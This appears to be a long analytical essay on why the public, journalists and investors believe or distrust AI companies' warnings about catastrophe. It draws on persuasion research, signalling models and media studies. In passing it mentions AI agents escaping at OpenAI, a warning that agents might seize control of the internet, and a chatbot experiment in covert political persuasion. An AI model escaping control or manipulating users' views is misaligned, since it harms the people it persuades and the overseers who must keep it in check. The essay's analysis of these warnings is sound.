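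Some participants learned that the lawyer had worked for environmental interests, and others learned that he had worked for industry. The first group thought he was sincere but expected his background to have distorted his view of the facts, a suspicion that Eagly, Wood and Chaiken called an expectation of knowledge bias. They found him less persuasive than the second group did, although the speech was the same.

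Participants also learned who was listening to the speech. When the audience consisted of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism, participants thought the lawyer was insincere and suspected him of telling his listeners what they wanted to hear. He was again less persuasive than when he gave the speech to the company's workers. This suspicion is an expectation of reporting bias, meaning that the speaker may not be saying what he knows.

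Some people who distrust AI warnings suspect knowledge bias. They say that safety researchers see danger everywhere because they spend all day looking for it. Others suspect reporting bias, saying, for example, that Altman is talking up his company. Only the second group is accusing anyone of dishonesty, but neither will be much persuaded by the warning.

Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion*, found that a reputation for bias damages a speaker's credibility even when people consider the speaker honest. Wallace's example, quoted by Courthouse News, is a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around. People don't believe her, even though they don't think she is lying. Bias, rather than dishonesty, is also the fairest charge against AI executives who are suspected of having talked themselves into thinking the world is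 safer if they build the technology.

Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who took the side listeners expected lost a little credibility but persuaded them as well as a speaker they knew nothing about. She also suspected that speaking against one's interest might not help if the message was too extreme. Listeners who find a position unacceptable may look for a bias in the speaker rather than consider that the facts led the speaker to it. If so, a chief executive who says that AI could kill everyone will have more trouble seeming honest than one who says it could help hackers, even if both statements would hurt their companies equally.

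### Recognising a sales pitch

In 1994, the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn over their lives about how and why others try to influence them. Children learn, for example, that the cartoon tiger on a cereal box is there to sell the cereal. Friestad and Wright argued that once people recognise something as a tactic, its meaning changes for them. A shop assistant's compliment may seem less sincere once the customer sees it as an attempt to sell a coat.

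Something like this probably happened with the phrase "too dangerous to release". Anyone who remembered GPT-2 as a publicity stunt could easily see Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos as another. Persuasion knowledge is useful, but it sometimes leads people to see a trick where there isn't one.

Spotting an ulterior motive also takes some attention. In experiments by Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000), people who imagined dealing with a flattering salesperson were less likely to suspect one than people who only watched, because the customer had more to think about. The difference shrank when the motive was obvious.

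Warning people in advance can also make them harder to persuade. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that tried to change their views. Some read a general warning first, and in one experiment a group was told the chatbot's motives. A short warning gave people some protection. Critics who tell the public that talk of extinction is marketing are giving a similar warning about AI companies. If it works as it did with the chatbots, people will be more resistant to the companies' message, and this may happen even if the message is true.

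People are less guarded when they think nobody is trying to persuade them. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, advertisers imitate private conversations and pay people to pose as delighted customers online, because a person with no stake in the sale seems trustworthy. Coxon's claim that executives admit to more fear in private may have made such an impression partly because it sounded like something the public wasn't supposed to hear.

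### What a company can credibly say

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when false as when true. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a listener can still learn something from it. In their model, a speaker knows the facts, a listener decides what to do, and how much the listener learns depends on how closely the interests of the two align.

Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and a company knows the number. The public wants its response to match the danger. The company wants a response 10 points stronger, perhaps because alarm sells its products. If the public believed whatever number it heard, the company would add 10. The public would learn to subtract 10, the company would then add 20, and soon the public could learn nothing from the numbers.

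The company can still credibly tell the public whether the danger is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). The public responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". If the true danger is exactly 30, the company would like a response of 40. Since 15 and 65 are both 25 points away from 40, the company is indifferent between the two words. Below 30 it prefers "low" and above 30 it prefers "high", so it has no reason to lie. If the company wanted a response 25 points too strong instead of 10, the public could learn nothing from what it said.

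Listeners who think a company gains moderately from alarm can reasonably take its warnings as a sign that something is wrong, but ignore the exact odds its executives quote. In the model, however, the public knows whether the company wants to overstate or understate the risk, and by how much. People don't even agree on whether AI companies want to overstate the risk or understate it.

Michael Spence's 1973 work on job applicants explains how a speaker can do better than cheap talk. Every applicant claims to be a good worker. In a simple version of Spence's example, a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. The employer offers 2 to anyone with a certain degree and 1 to everyone else. If the effort of studying for the degree is as bad as losing 0.75 in pay for a productive worker and 1.5 for an unproductive one, only the productive worker will get the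 degree, because it raises pay by 1. The employer can then tell the two apart, even if the degree teaches nothing.

A degree is a costly signal of productivity because it is harder for less productive workers to earn. An act that is equally hard for everyone doesn't help listeners tell people apart. Anthropic's television advertisement with the burning house must have been expensive, but it would have cost the same if nobody at the company feared AI. Resigning in protest is different because any employee who does it loses his salary and shares, but only one who thinks his work might help to kill people is relieved to stop.

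An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 1,000 speakers who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and 1,000 posers who don't, so a listener starts at even odds that any one of them is sincere. Of the sincere speakers, 80% give a public warning, as do 60% of the posers. Among those who give a warning, 10% of the sincere speakers and 1% of the posers then resign over it.

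| What the listener has seen | Sincere speakers | Posers | Chance that the speaker is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| A warning | 800 | 600 | 57% |
| A warning and a resignation | 80 | 6 | 93% |

Listeners can judge a speaker's sincerity much better from the resignation than from the warning, because a sincere speaker is ten times as likely as an insincere one to resign but only slightly more likely to give a warning.

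None of these figures depends on whether AI is dangerous. All 80 of the sincere speakers who resigned could be mistaken, and the chance that a speaker who resigned was sincere would still be 93%. To learn about the danger itself, the listener would have to know how much more often people in the speaker's position come to believe in a danger when it is real than when it isn't. If AI researchers were equally likely to become afraid either way, their sincerity would be no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

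### Confession or boast

People who argue about AI companies' motives mostly disagree about the share of posers who would give a warning, which this example sets at 60%. Someone who thinks talk of danger drives customers away will expect few posers to warn. If only 10% of them would, a warning raises the chance that the speaker is sincere from 50% to 89%. Someone who thinks danger sells AI may expect 90% of posers to warn, compared with 80% of sincere speakers. For this listener, the same warning lowers the chance that the speaker is sincere from 50% to 47%.

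Both listeners have reasoned correctly, but from different assumptions about what the company gains from its warning. As a result, one has heard the company admit something damaging about its product, and the other has heard it boast. Repeating the warning more often or more gravely won't resolve their disagreement.

Gioino thinks the engineers, buyers and investors who take Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence would probably have trusted its motives anyway. To explain the effect on everyone else, she borrows an idea from the linguist George Lakoff, who observed that people told not to think of an elephant have to picture one first. She argues that Anthropic's constant talk about safety similarly makes people think of danger. Amodei disagrees that executives' comments about risk have hurt the industry. He wrote on X that the public has a poor opinion of AI because companies have not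 yet delivered enough of the benefits they promised, such as cures for diseases.

Amodei's defence makes it harder to treat his warnings as statements against interest. If they haven't put the public off, they have harmed his company less than people supposed, and someone insincere could also have given them at little risk.

Listeners might find it easier to trust someone who has changed sides, as Hinton did when he began to warn about technology he had spent his life developing. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tested this in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* with Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who campaigned against genetically modified crops before coming to support them. In 2017 they showed each of 727 American adults one of three videos from a talk by Lynas. In the first he only argued for the crops. In the second he also described what he used to believe, and in the third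 he explained why he had changed his mind.

Lyons and colleagues expected that admitting a mistake might make Lynas look more honest, but it didn't measurably do so. On a seven-point scale, viewers rated his credibility 0.02 points higher in the second video than in the first and 0.13 points higher in the third. Neither difference was statistically significant. Viewers did rate his arguments about 0.28 points stronger in both the second and third videos than in the first, and people who found the arguments stronger were more favourable to the crops. His explanation of why he changed his mind added nothing further.

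This experiment was a weak test of credibility, because 54% of the people who saw the first video also said that Lynas had changed his mind, perhaps because they already knew about him or guessed. Lynas had also moved from alarm to reassurance, the opposite of Hinton and Bengio, and Lyons and colleagues warn that the direction of the change might matter. If the result carries over to AI, Hinton's change of mind helps mainly by getting people to take his reasons seriously.

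Converts have limited influence on people who have already made up their minds. In *Re-Routing Persuasion*, Conlin, Kumble and colleagues tested messages from converts and from ordinary advocates on Americans who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. The converts' messages improved attitudes to vaccination more than the advocates' did, but did not directly reduce resistance to it.

### When nothing happens

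In Aesop's fable, villagers stop believing a boy who has cried wolf too often. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz produced a similar effect in the laboratory in the 1980s. After he threatened people with electric shocks and then cancelled the shocks, the next threat frightened them less.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different rates of false alarms. They estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher, presumably because fewer people took shelter. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found little sign of this effect among South Carolina residents who had been told to leave for two hurricanes that came ashore further north. Most didn't treat the earlier false alarm as a reason to ignore the next order, and they seem to have understood that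 a hurricane can change course.

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) gave participants forecasts of varying accuracy and had them decide whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms made people trust the forecasts somewhat less. Adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than a modest cut in false alarms did. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of freezing and the road doesn't freeze, the forecast wasn't obviously wrong.

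Weather forecasters can count their false alarms because each warning has a time and a place, which most warnings about AI lack. Suppose someone said in 2023 that AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years, or roughly 1% a year. If this was right, there was a 97% chance that the next three years would pass without one, compared with 100% if there was no danger at all. Three quiet years are therefore almost no evidence against the warning, although many people will feel that it was a false alarm.

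Listeners remember the fear about GPT-2, which Altman himself has called misplaced. Amodei's warning that AI agents might seize control of the internet could damage his credibility in a similar way, because people are more likely to remember the six to twelve months he mentioned than the condition he attached.

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years repairing computer systems before 1 January 2000, when many older ones were due to misread the date. Little went wrong, and some people decided that the problem had been invented. If AI companies fix a dangerous flaw because somebody warned them, the public may never see evidence that the warning was justified.

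Distrust of a source can also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles attributed to either a trustworthy source, such as the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, or an untrustworthy one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the trustworthy sources changed many more minds. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because students tended to separate what they had read from where it came from. Later researchers found this "sleeper effect" hard to reproduce except under particular conditions. When it occurs, a person who dismisses Altman's warning about engineered diseases as marketing might worry about them a month later without recalling who raised the subject.

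### Warning people and building it anyway

Research on climate scientists suggests how people might react to executives who warn about AI while building it. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) had Americans read about a researcher who advised the public to use less energy. Participants found the advice less credible and were less willing to follow it if the researcher used a lot of energy at home, even though that has no bearing on whether the climate is warming. An executive who calls for a slowdown while ordering more chips has a worse problem, because the chips could contribute to the danger he describes.

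Admitting the inconsistency may help. Jillian Jordan and colleagues argued in 2017 that people dislike hypocrites because, by condemning others, hypocrites imply that they behave better than they do. In their experiments, participants were much more lenient towards someone who condemned a fault and admitted having it. Amodei and Altman openly say they are building powerful AI, so by this account they should get some credit for honesty. But those experiments covered everyday faults such as wasting energy, and nobody has shown that people are as forgiving of someone who admits to building something that might kill them.

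### Experiments with AI warnings

Most experiments on AI warnings vary what participants read more than who supposedly wrote it. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, compared headlines about different harms. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views. It also had some participants read articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind.

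*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of the messenger. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Each AI expert read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was by Stuart Russell, and another was by the technologist Bill Joy, whose warning was mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention existential risk. But the writers differ in their arguments as well as their reputations, so if experts responded better to Russell than to Aschenbrenner, it would be hard to know why.

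A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same text and change only the person it was attributed to, such as Anthropic's chief executive, an employee who had resigned or a professor with no ties to the industry. Researchers would ask separately whether the speaker was honest, whether the speaker was biased and whether AI was dangerous. Otherwise, the results would not distinguish people who thought the chief executive was honestly mistaken from those who thought he was lying.

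Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied the audience at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then had 13 minutes for questions.

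Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. Of these, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

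Those who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

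The last row reflects two experts lowering their estimates, so it's poor evidence that experts found Soares unconvincing. Familiar listeners may have changed their views less because they had already heard the arguments. They started out no more or less worried than the newcomers.

Confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the event to 96% after it, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

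The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and the matched results leave out half of them. There was no control group that heard a different talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to give higher answers after an hour with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk.

The survey had no question about whether the audience thought Soares was honest. He doesn't sell AI, which may have helped him, but he did have a book to sell, and a bookshop was one of the hosts. A suspicious listener could have discounted his warning because of the book, just as others discount Amodei's because of Anthropic's shares.

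## How do journalists treat the warnings?

Most people hear about AI warnings through the news, so journalists usually decide which part of a warning reaches them and whether they learn, for example, that the speaker's company is about to sell shares. These decisions depend partly on what the journalist thinks of the warning and partly on newsroom habits that long predate AI.

### Newsroom habits

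Reporters learn to ask who benefits. Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, tells reporters in a Global Investigative Journalism Network video to question the stories technology companies promote and to look at who holds power. Hayden Field, who covers AI for The Verge, also lists power dynamics and regulation among the things that drive her work (Roush, 2025, *What's driving AI coverage for Fields of The Verge*).

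But reporters also depend on the companies. Only OpenAI can describe an unreleased OpenAI model, and product launches regularly give reporters stories. SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* says a reader who opens three news sites after a big launch will probably find similar stories. A few specialists also write a large share of the coverage. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, cite a count in which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles published by four British and American outlets over 11 years. Someone with that much experience can spot an exaggeration, but also needs sources at the companies to keep talking to them.

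Editors give more coverage to a new dispute than to a warning they have heard before. Anthropic warned about AI throughout 2025, but it got only 4% of that year's coverage of AI companies, against 22% for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* by CARMA, which measures media coverage for companies and their publicists. Anthropic's share rose to 17% in the first half of 2026. In CARMA's next study, *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) attributes the rise to the company's clashes with the US government over military AI and export controls. Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos in those months, so the clashes may not explain the whole rise.

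When experts disagree, reporters often quote one from each side. This misled readers about climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about half of a sample of articles in four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although most climate scientists already accepted the human role. Quoting both sides is less misleading for AI, because Hinton and LeCun disagree about the risk of extinction and many experts share each view. But readers can't learn from one quotation each how many experts hold either view, or why.

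Coxon's resignation suited several of these habits because he was an insider attacking his own employer shortly before it sold shares. A professor who has given the same warning for ten years is much less likely to make the front page.

### How much of the coverage is about extinction?

Researchers who study news coverage usually take a large sample of articles and record the same features of each, such as its tone or the harms it mentions.

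The newest of these content analyses, *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 about other subjects. The articles came from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and appeared between January 2022 and September 2024. Two language models stated the moral of each story and rated its tone. North American stories about AI had more morals about risk, greed and exploitation, and fewer about progress and cooperation.

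However, North American news was gloomy about other subjects too. Piper and Pearman estimated that an article there had a 33% chance of being negative if it was about AI and 41% if it wasn't. In the other regions, the chance for AI articles was 13% to 15%. When they adjusted for tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. That adjustment probably goes too far, because warning about AI tends to make a story's tone negative. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence that American reporters don't single out AI for negative coverage.

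Sanchis's more recent figures cover 6,006 articles in 500 outlets across 45 markets between January and June 2026. The share of positive articles fell to 47% from 57% in 2025, while the share of negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. AI as an existential threat was one of 16 recurring storylines Sanchis followed, but it was not among the four most common, which were AI as a boost to productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the arms race between countries. *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (Constructive Institute, 2026), based on 498 articles that researchers read and coded by hand, also found that coverage of AI in companies was more often positive than negative.

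*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the best estimate of how often the news mentions extinction. It covers 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's model GPT-4o classified 16,312 of these as describing at least one harm and sorted the harms into categories. Existential risks, which included loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24% of those 16,312 articles, and societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%.

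That makes about 1,200 articles on existential risk, or less than 3% of everything the researchers collected. The figure is rough because GPT-4o put 14.6% of a test sample into a plainly wrong category when they checked it against their own judgement, and because they couldn't collect most articles behind paywalls. Counting articles also gives a magazine cover the same weight as a paragraph near the end of a business story, so extinction may have been more prominent than its share of articles. Still, the count makes it hard to argue that extinction had pushed other harms out of the news by late 2024.

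Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same three researchers, found that when right-leaning American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they tended to discuss catastrophe and loss of control, while left-leaning ones tended to discuss unreliable products with weak safeguards. Safety failures and limitations of every kind appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that described a harm, while social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3%. All these articles came out before President Trump called the warnings a hoax, so right-leaning outlets may treat them differently now.

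### Whose voices, and whose motives?

Business people supply much of what readers hear about AI. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students code 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted the people quoted in the *New York Times* alone. An older British study, summarised in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, counted each source once, no matter how often it appeared.

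| Study | Coverage | Share from business |
|---|---|---|
| Sanchis | 500 outlets, January–June 2026 | 55% of commentators were executives |
| Barakat | *New York Times*, January–March 2024 | 67% of people quoted worked in commercial technology |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, July 2021–June 2022 | 75% of articles cited someone from a business |
| Reuters Institute | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | 33% of sources came from industry |

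The studies counted different things, so the table can't show whether reliance on business is growing. Sanchis's count of executives also includes people who only buy AI. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives.

Barakat also noticed that the *New York Times* called people inside the industry "experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Academics and campaigners mostly appeared as sceptics, whatever they had said. A reader could easily conclude that the companies know the facts and everyone else only has doubts.

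Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether each source had a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers who had helped build it. When every source had a stake, 71% of articles were mainly positive. This fell to 46% when the journalist also quoted someone without a stake, and to 12% when nobody quoted had one. Part of the difference is probably because journalists who are already writing a critical story look for critics. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in the *New York Times* were mainly negative, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

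These results count against the theory that companies use the press to spread fear. In 2021 and 2022, the articles that presented only companies' views mostly praised their products, and only a few of the 208 mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. But these articles predate ChatGPT, and companies' publicity may have changed since.

No published study seems to measure how often journalists question the motive behind an AI warning. Vicsek and colleagues come closest, but they recorded whether a source had a stake, not whether the journalist asked if it had influenced the source. Piper and Pearman found that greed was one of the morals that distinguished North American stories, but a story about greed might concern copyright or fraud rather than warnings about AI. To measure suspicion properly, researchers would have to collect only stories about warnings and record whether each one mentions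 what the speaker stands to gain and whether it examines the evidence for the danger.

### Four outlets in September 2026

Without such a study, the best available evidence is how particular outlets covered the same events. In September 2026, those events were Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's public support for him and Amodei's call for a slower pace. A journalist could investigate whether AI might cause a catastrophe, question the motives of the people who said it might, or simply report their warnings.

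The Associated Press focused on motive in its story of 27 September, which ABC News carried. The agency opened by asking what the companies had to gain from the warnings, and suggested political influence before the midterm elections and money from the coming share sales. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the agency that talk of existential risk had again drawn attention away from dangers that exist today, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. In the same story, Anthropic said it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

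This was a fair but limited test of the motive, since it relied on outsiders' opinions about what the companies wanted. The story did much less to examine whether the danger was real. It also listed hacking by AI agents among the awkward subjects that the warnings distract from, even though Amodei had cited OpenAI's escaped agents as a reason to slow down.

Axios treated the public reaction as the news. It counted more than 110 million views of Coxon's post as of 9 September and reported that a specialists' argument had reached lawmakers and investors. It noted that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for "fear marketing", and replied that influential people had held Hubinger's view for years. This is a quick and reasonable test of the motive, but two of the three people Axios named, Musk and Amodei, run AI companies themselves. Axios didn't test the claim itself, and it repeated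 estimates of 10% to 25% without explaining how anyone had reached them, though it helpfully pointed out that a researcher may say "10%" to express enormous uncertainty.

*Fortune* published both news and opinion. On the afternoon of 10 September, its business editor asked why this warning had spread when so many others hadn't (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Less than three hours later, the magazine published a commentary by its senior AI reporter (Forlini 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). She complained that Coxon had offered "no proof", and wanted emails, screenshots or examples of executives ignoring a danger. She also thought that giving up his Anthropic shares protected him from the charge of profiting.

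Forlini therefore looked at both the claim and the motive. The documents she asked for would show whether the companies had been negligent, but that is only part of what Coxon said, and no screenshot could show that a future system would kill everyone. Still, she had good reason to want documents, since regulators can act more easily on a specific failure than on a general fear.

Outside the United States, *Gulf News* reported Amodei's call under a headline saying that Altman and Musk agreed with him. The headline did not address whether his claim was true or what motivated it, and readers could find agreement among three competitors either reassuring or alarming. The *Irish Examiner* had been more sceptical of an earlier Anthropic warning. In June, its article *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as 'clever marketing trick'* (Brennan, 2026) reported Irish experts' doubts about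 both Anthropic's motive and the evidence that AI could escape human control, but the headline mentioned only the motive.

Some commentators cared less about either question than about who should be responsible for the risk. In *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, published by Salon on 12 September, Galbraith (2026) asks whether companies that warn about their models should have to deal with the risk. This framing has the advantage that readers can consider it without first deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

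### Too credulous or too cynical?

Critics of the press often complain that reporters repeat predictions of extinction without asking what supports them. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites *Time*'s June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accuses prestigious newspapers of the scaremongering people expect from tabloids. Its example, "If we don't master AI, it will master us", comes from a guest essay in the *New York Times*, so it shows what the editors considered worth printing rather than how their reporters treat evidence.

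Axios's list of probabilities illustrates this complaint better. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a 10% risk, so Hubinger's number is a personal judgement. A reporter could ask him what he based it on, whether it had changed in the past year and what would make him lower it. Readers would learn more from his answers than from seeing his number beside Hinton's.

Freethink instead says journalists should tell readers that two communities shaped the debate: the rationalists, who try to improve human reasoning, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. This would help readers notice when several worried experts have learned from the same people and so aren't independent, but it wouldn't show whether the experts were right.

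People who take the warnings seriously can complain of the opposite, that journalists explain why a company would say something but never examine whether it is true. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) is a good example. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems. He writes that American cigarette executives decided in 1953 to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead avoid regulation by flooding the public with possible future risks.

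The comparison shows how much evidence a charge like this needs. Historians know what the cigarette companies intended because courts forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents. Nobody has comparable papers from the AI companies. The tobacco industry also denied that its product was harmful, whereas AI companies say that theirs might be dangerous, so their behaviour is harder to explain as an ordinary defence against regulation.

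The BBC asked a similar question in May 2026 in "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", an article that Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) describes. In the BBC article, the linguist Emily Bender called the warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". Her objection is about evidence as well as motive, so stories about motive don't always ignore the facts. But the BBC's headline assumed that the companies want people to be afraid, which is disputed.

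Both complaints can be true of the same story. A journalist might quote a 10% chance of extinction, mention that the speaker's company is about to sell shares, and leave readers unable to judge either the risk or the speaker's sincerity. This is probably partly because a reporter can confirm a share sale in minutes, but needs days and some technical knowledge to assess a claim about loss of control. The European Science-Media Hub's *Covering AI* (2026) describes a workshop, planned by the journalist Svea Eckert, where reporters would practise checking claims by companies and researchers to avoid being misled by hype or doom.

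Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* argues that journalists still ask about motives too rarely. It says they dwell on killer machines but play down how often wealthy insiders promote that fear, partly to distract from more realistic criticism. Without a count of how often reporters ask about motives, neither side can show that the press as a whole is too trusting or too suspicious.

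*Less hype, more drama*, by João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit, examined AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. It found that all three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change, and presented its arrival as inevitable but its effects as uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, because it left little space for people who want to resist the technology altogether. If he is right, a frightening story can help the industry even when the reporter distrusts it.

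### What journalists believe

No survey seems to have asked journalists whether they believe AI companies' warnings, but some have asked about journalists' own work. In PR Newswire's *Quick Takeaways from the 2026 State of the Media Report* (2026), 43% of respondents called coping with AI in journalism their top challenge, and only 21% had never used AI in their work. For Pulitzer Center's *From Hype to Reality* (2025), researchers interested in training, collaboration and audiences collected 90 survey responses and held 12 interviews in 2024 to find ways to improve reporting on AI.

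We have to infer what journalists believe from what they publish and from occasional remarks about how they work. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck, often turns to academics who have studied the subject for decades (Roush, 2026, *Krietzberg on approaching the AI beat with skepticism*). This suggests that he doesn't take companies at their word, but not that he thinks they are lying. In Forlini's piece, Krietzberg objected that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company's practices. Forlini was unusually direct about her own view, calling the danger "incredibly serious" and wanting to hear from more insiders, even as she criticised Coxon for being vague.

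She could say so because she was writing commentary. The conventions of news reporting hide most of what the writer thinks, and an editor usually writes the headline. A reporter who is very worried about superintelligence and one who thinks it is nonsense might write nearly identical articles.

Journalists can also benefit from how they treat a warning. Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025) argue in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* that news organisations can win attention and standing either by joining in with hype or by resisting it. Frightening headlines attract readers, but scepticism can also bring recognition. MIT Technology Review's series questioning the industry's promises, for example, was a finalist for a prize, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*.

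## How do investors and executives read the warnings?

Critics who call the warnings advertising usually think they are aimed at investors. Unlike newspaper readers, who can ignore a 10% chance of catastrophe, someone who might buy shares in Anthropic has to decide how that chance affects the company's value.

### Power or cost

An investor can take a warning as evidence that the product is powerful and will earn a lot of money, or as a forecast of lawsuits, regulation, security costs and angry customers.

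| After a warning | If investors hear "powerful product" | If investors hear "future costs" |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own shares | Rise | Fall |
| Its fundraising | Higher valuations | Lower valuations or tougher terms |
| Rivals with similar models | Rise | Fall, if new rules would cover them too |
| Chipmakers | Rise, as companies race to buy chips | Fall, if companies slow down |

Most investors presumably take a warning as a sign of both stronger technology and higher costs. Suppose an investor gives an AI company a 20% chance of being worth $5 trillion and an 80% chance of being worth $500 billion, an average of $1.4 trillion. A warning persuades her that the technology is stronger than she thought, so she raises the 20% to 30%, and the average rises to $1.85 trillion. If the warning also makes her expect $300 billion in legal, security and other costs, she will value the company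 at $1.55 trillion, still more than before. If she expects $600 billion in costs, she will value it at $1.25 trillion, less than before the warning.

The risk of extinction hardly affects this calculation. If everyone dies, shares in Anthropic will be worthless, but so will shares in Coca-Cola and money in the bank, so an investor who fears extinction has no financial reason to prefer one to another. Shareholders also can't lose more than they paid, so if an AI system did $10 trillion of damage, most of the loss would fall on other people. A high share price therefore doesn't show that investors disbelieve the warnings.

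Interest rates may be better evidence of what investors believe. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expected either to die soon or to become vastly richer would save less, which would push long-term rates up. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that long-term American bond yields mostly fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In their model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. But investors may react differently to warnings than to releases.

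### What Anthropic told the people buying its shares

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. It is the longest account of AI risk that a frontier company has written for investors.

Much of Anthropic's SEC filing is optimistic. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company wrote that AI would change the economy more than electricity or the internet had, and could bring cures for major diseases within reach. The risk section covers more than 90 pages. In its most quoted sentence, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI, if built or run without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

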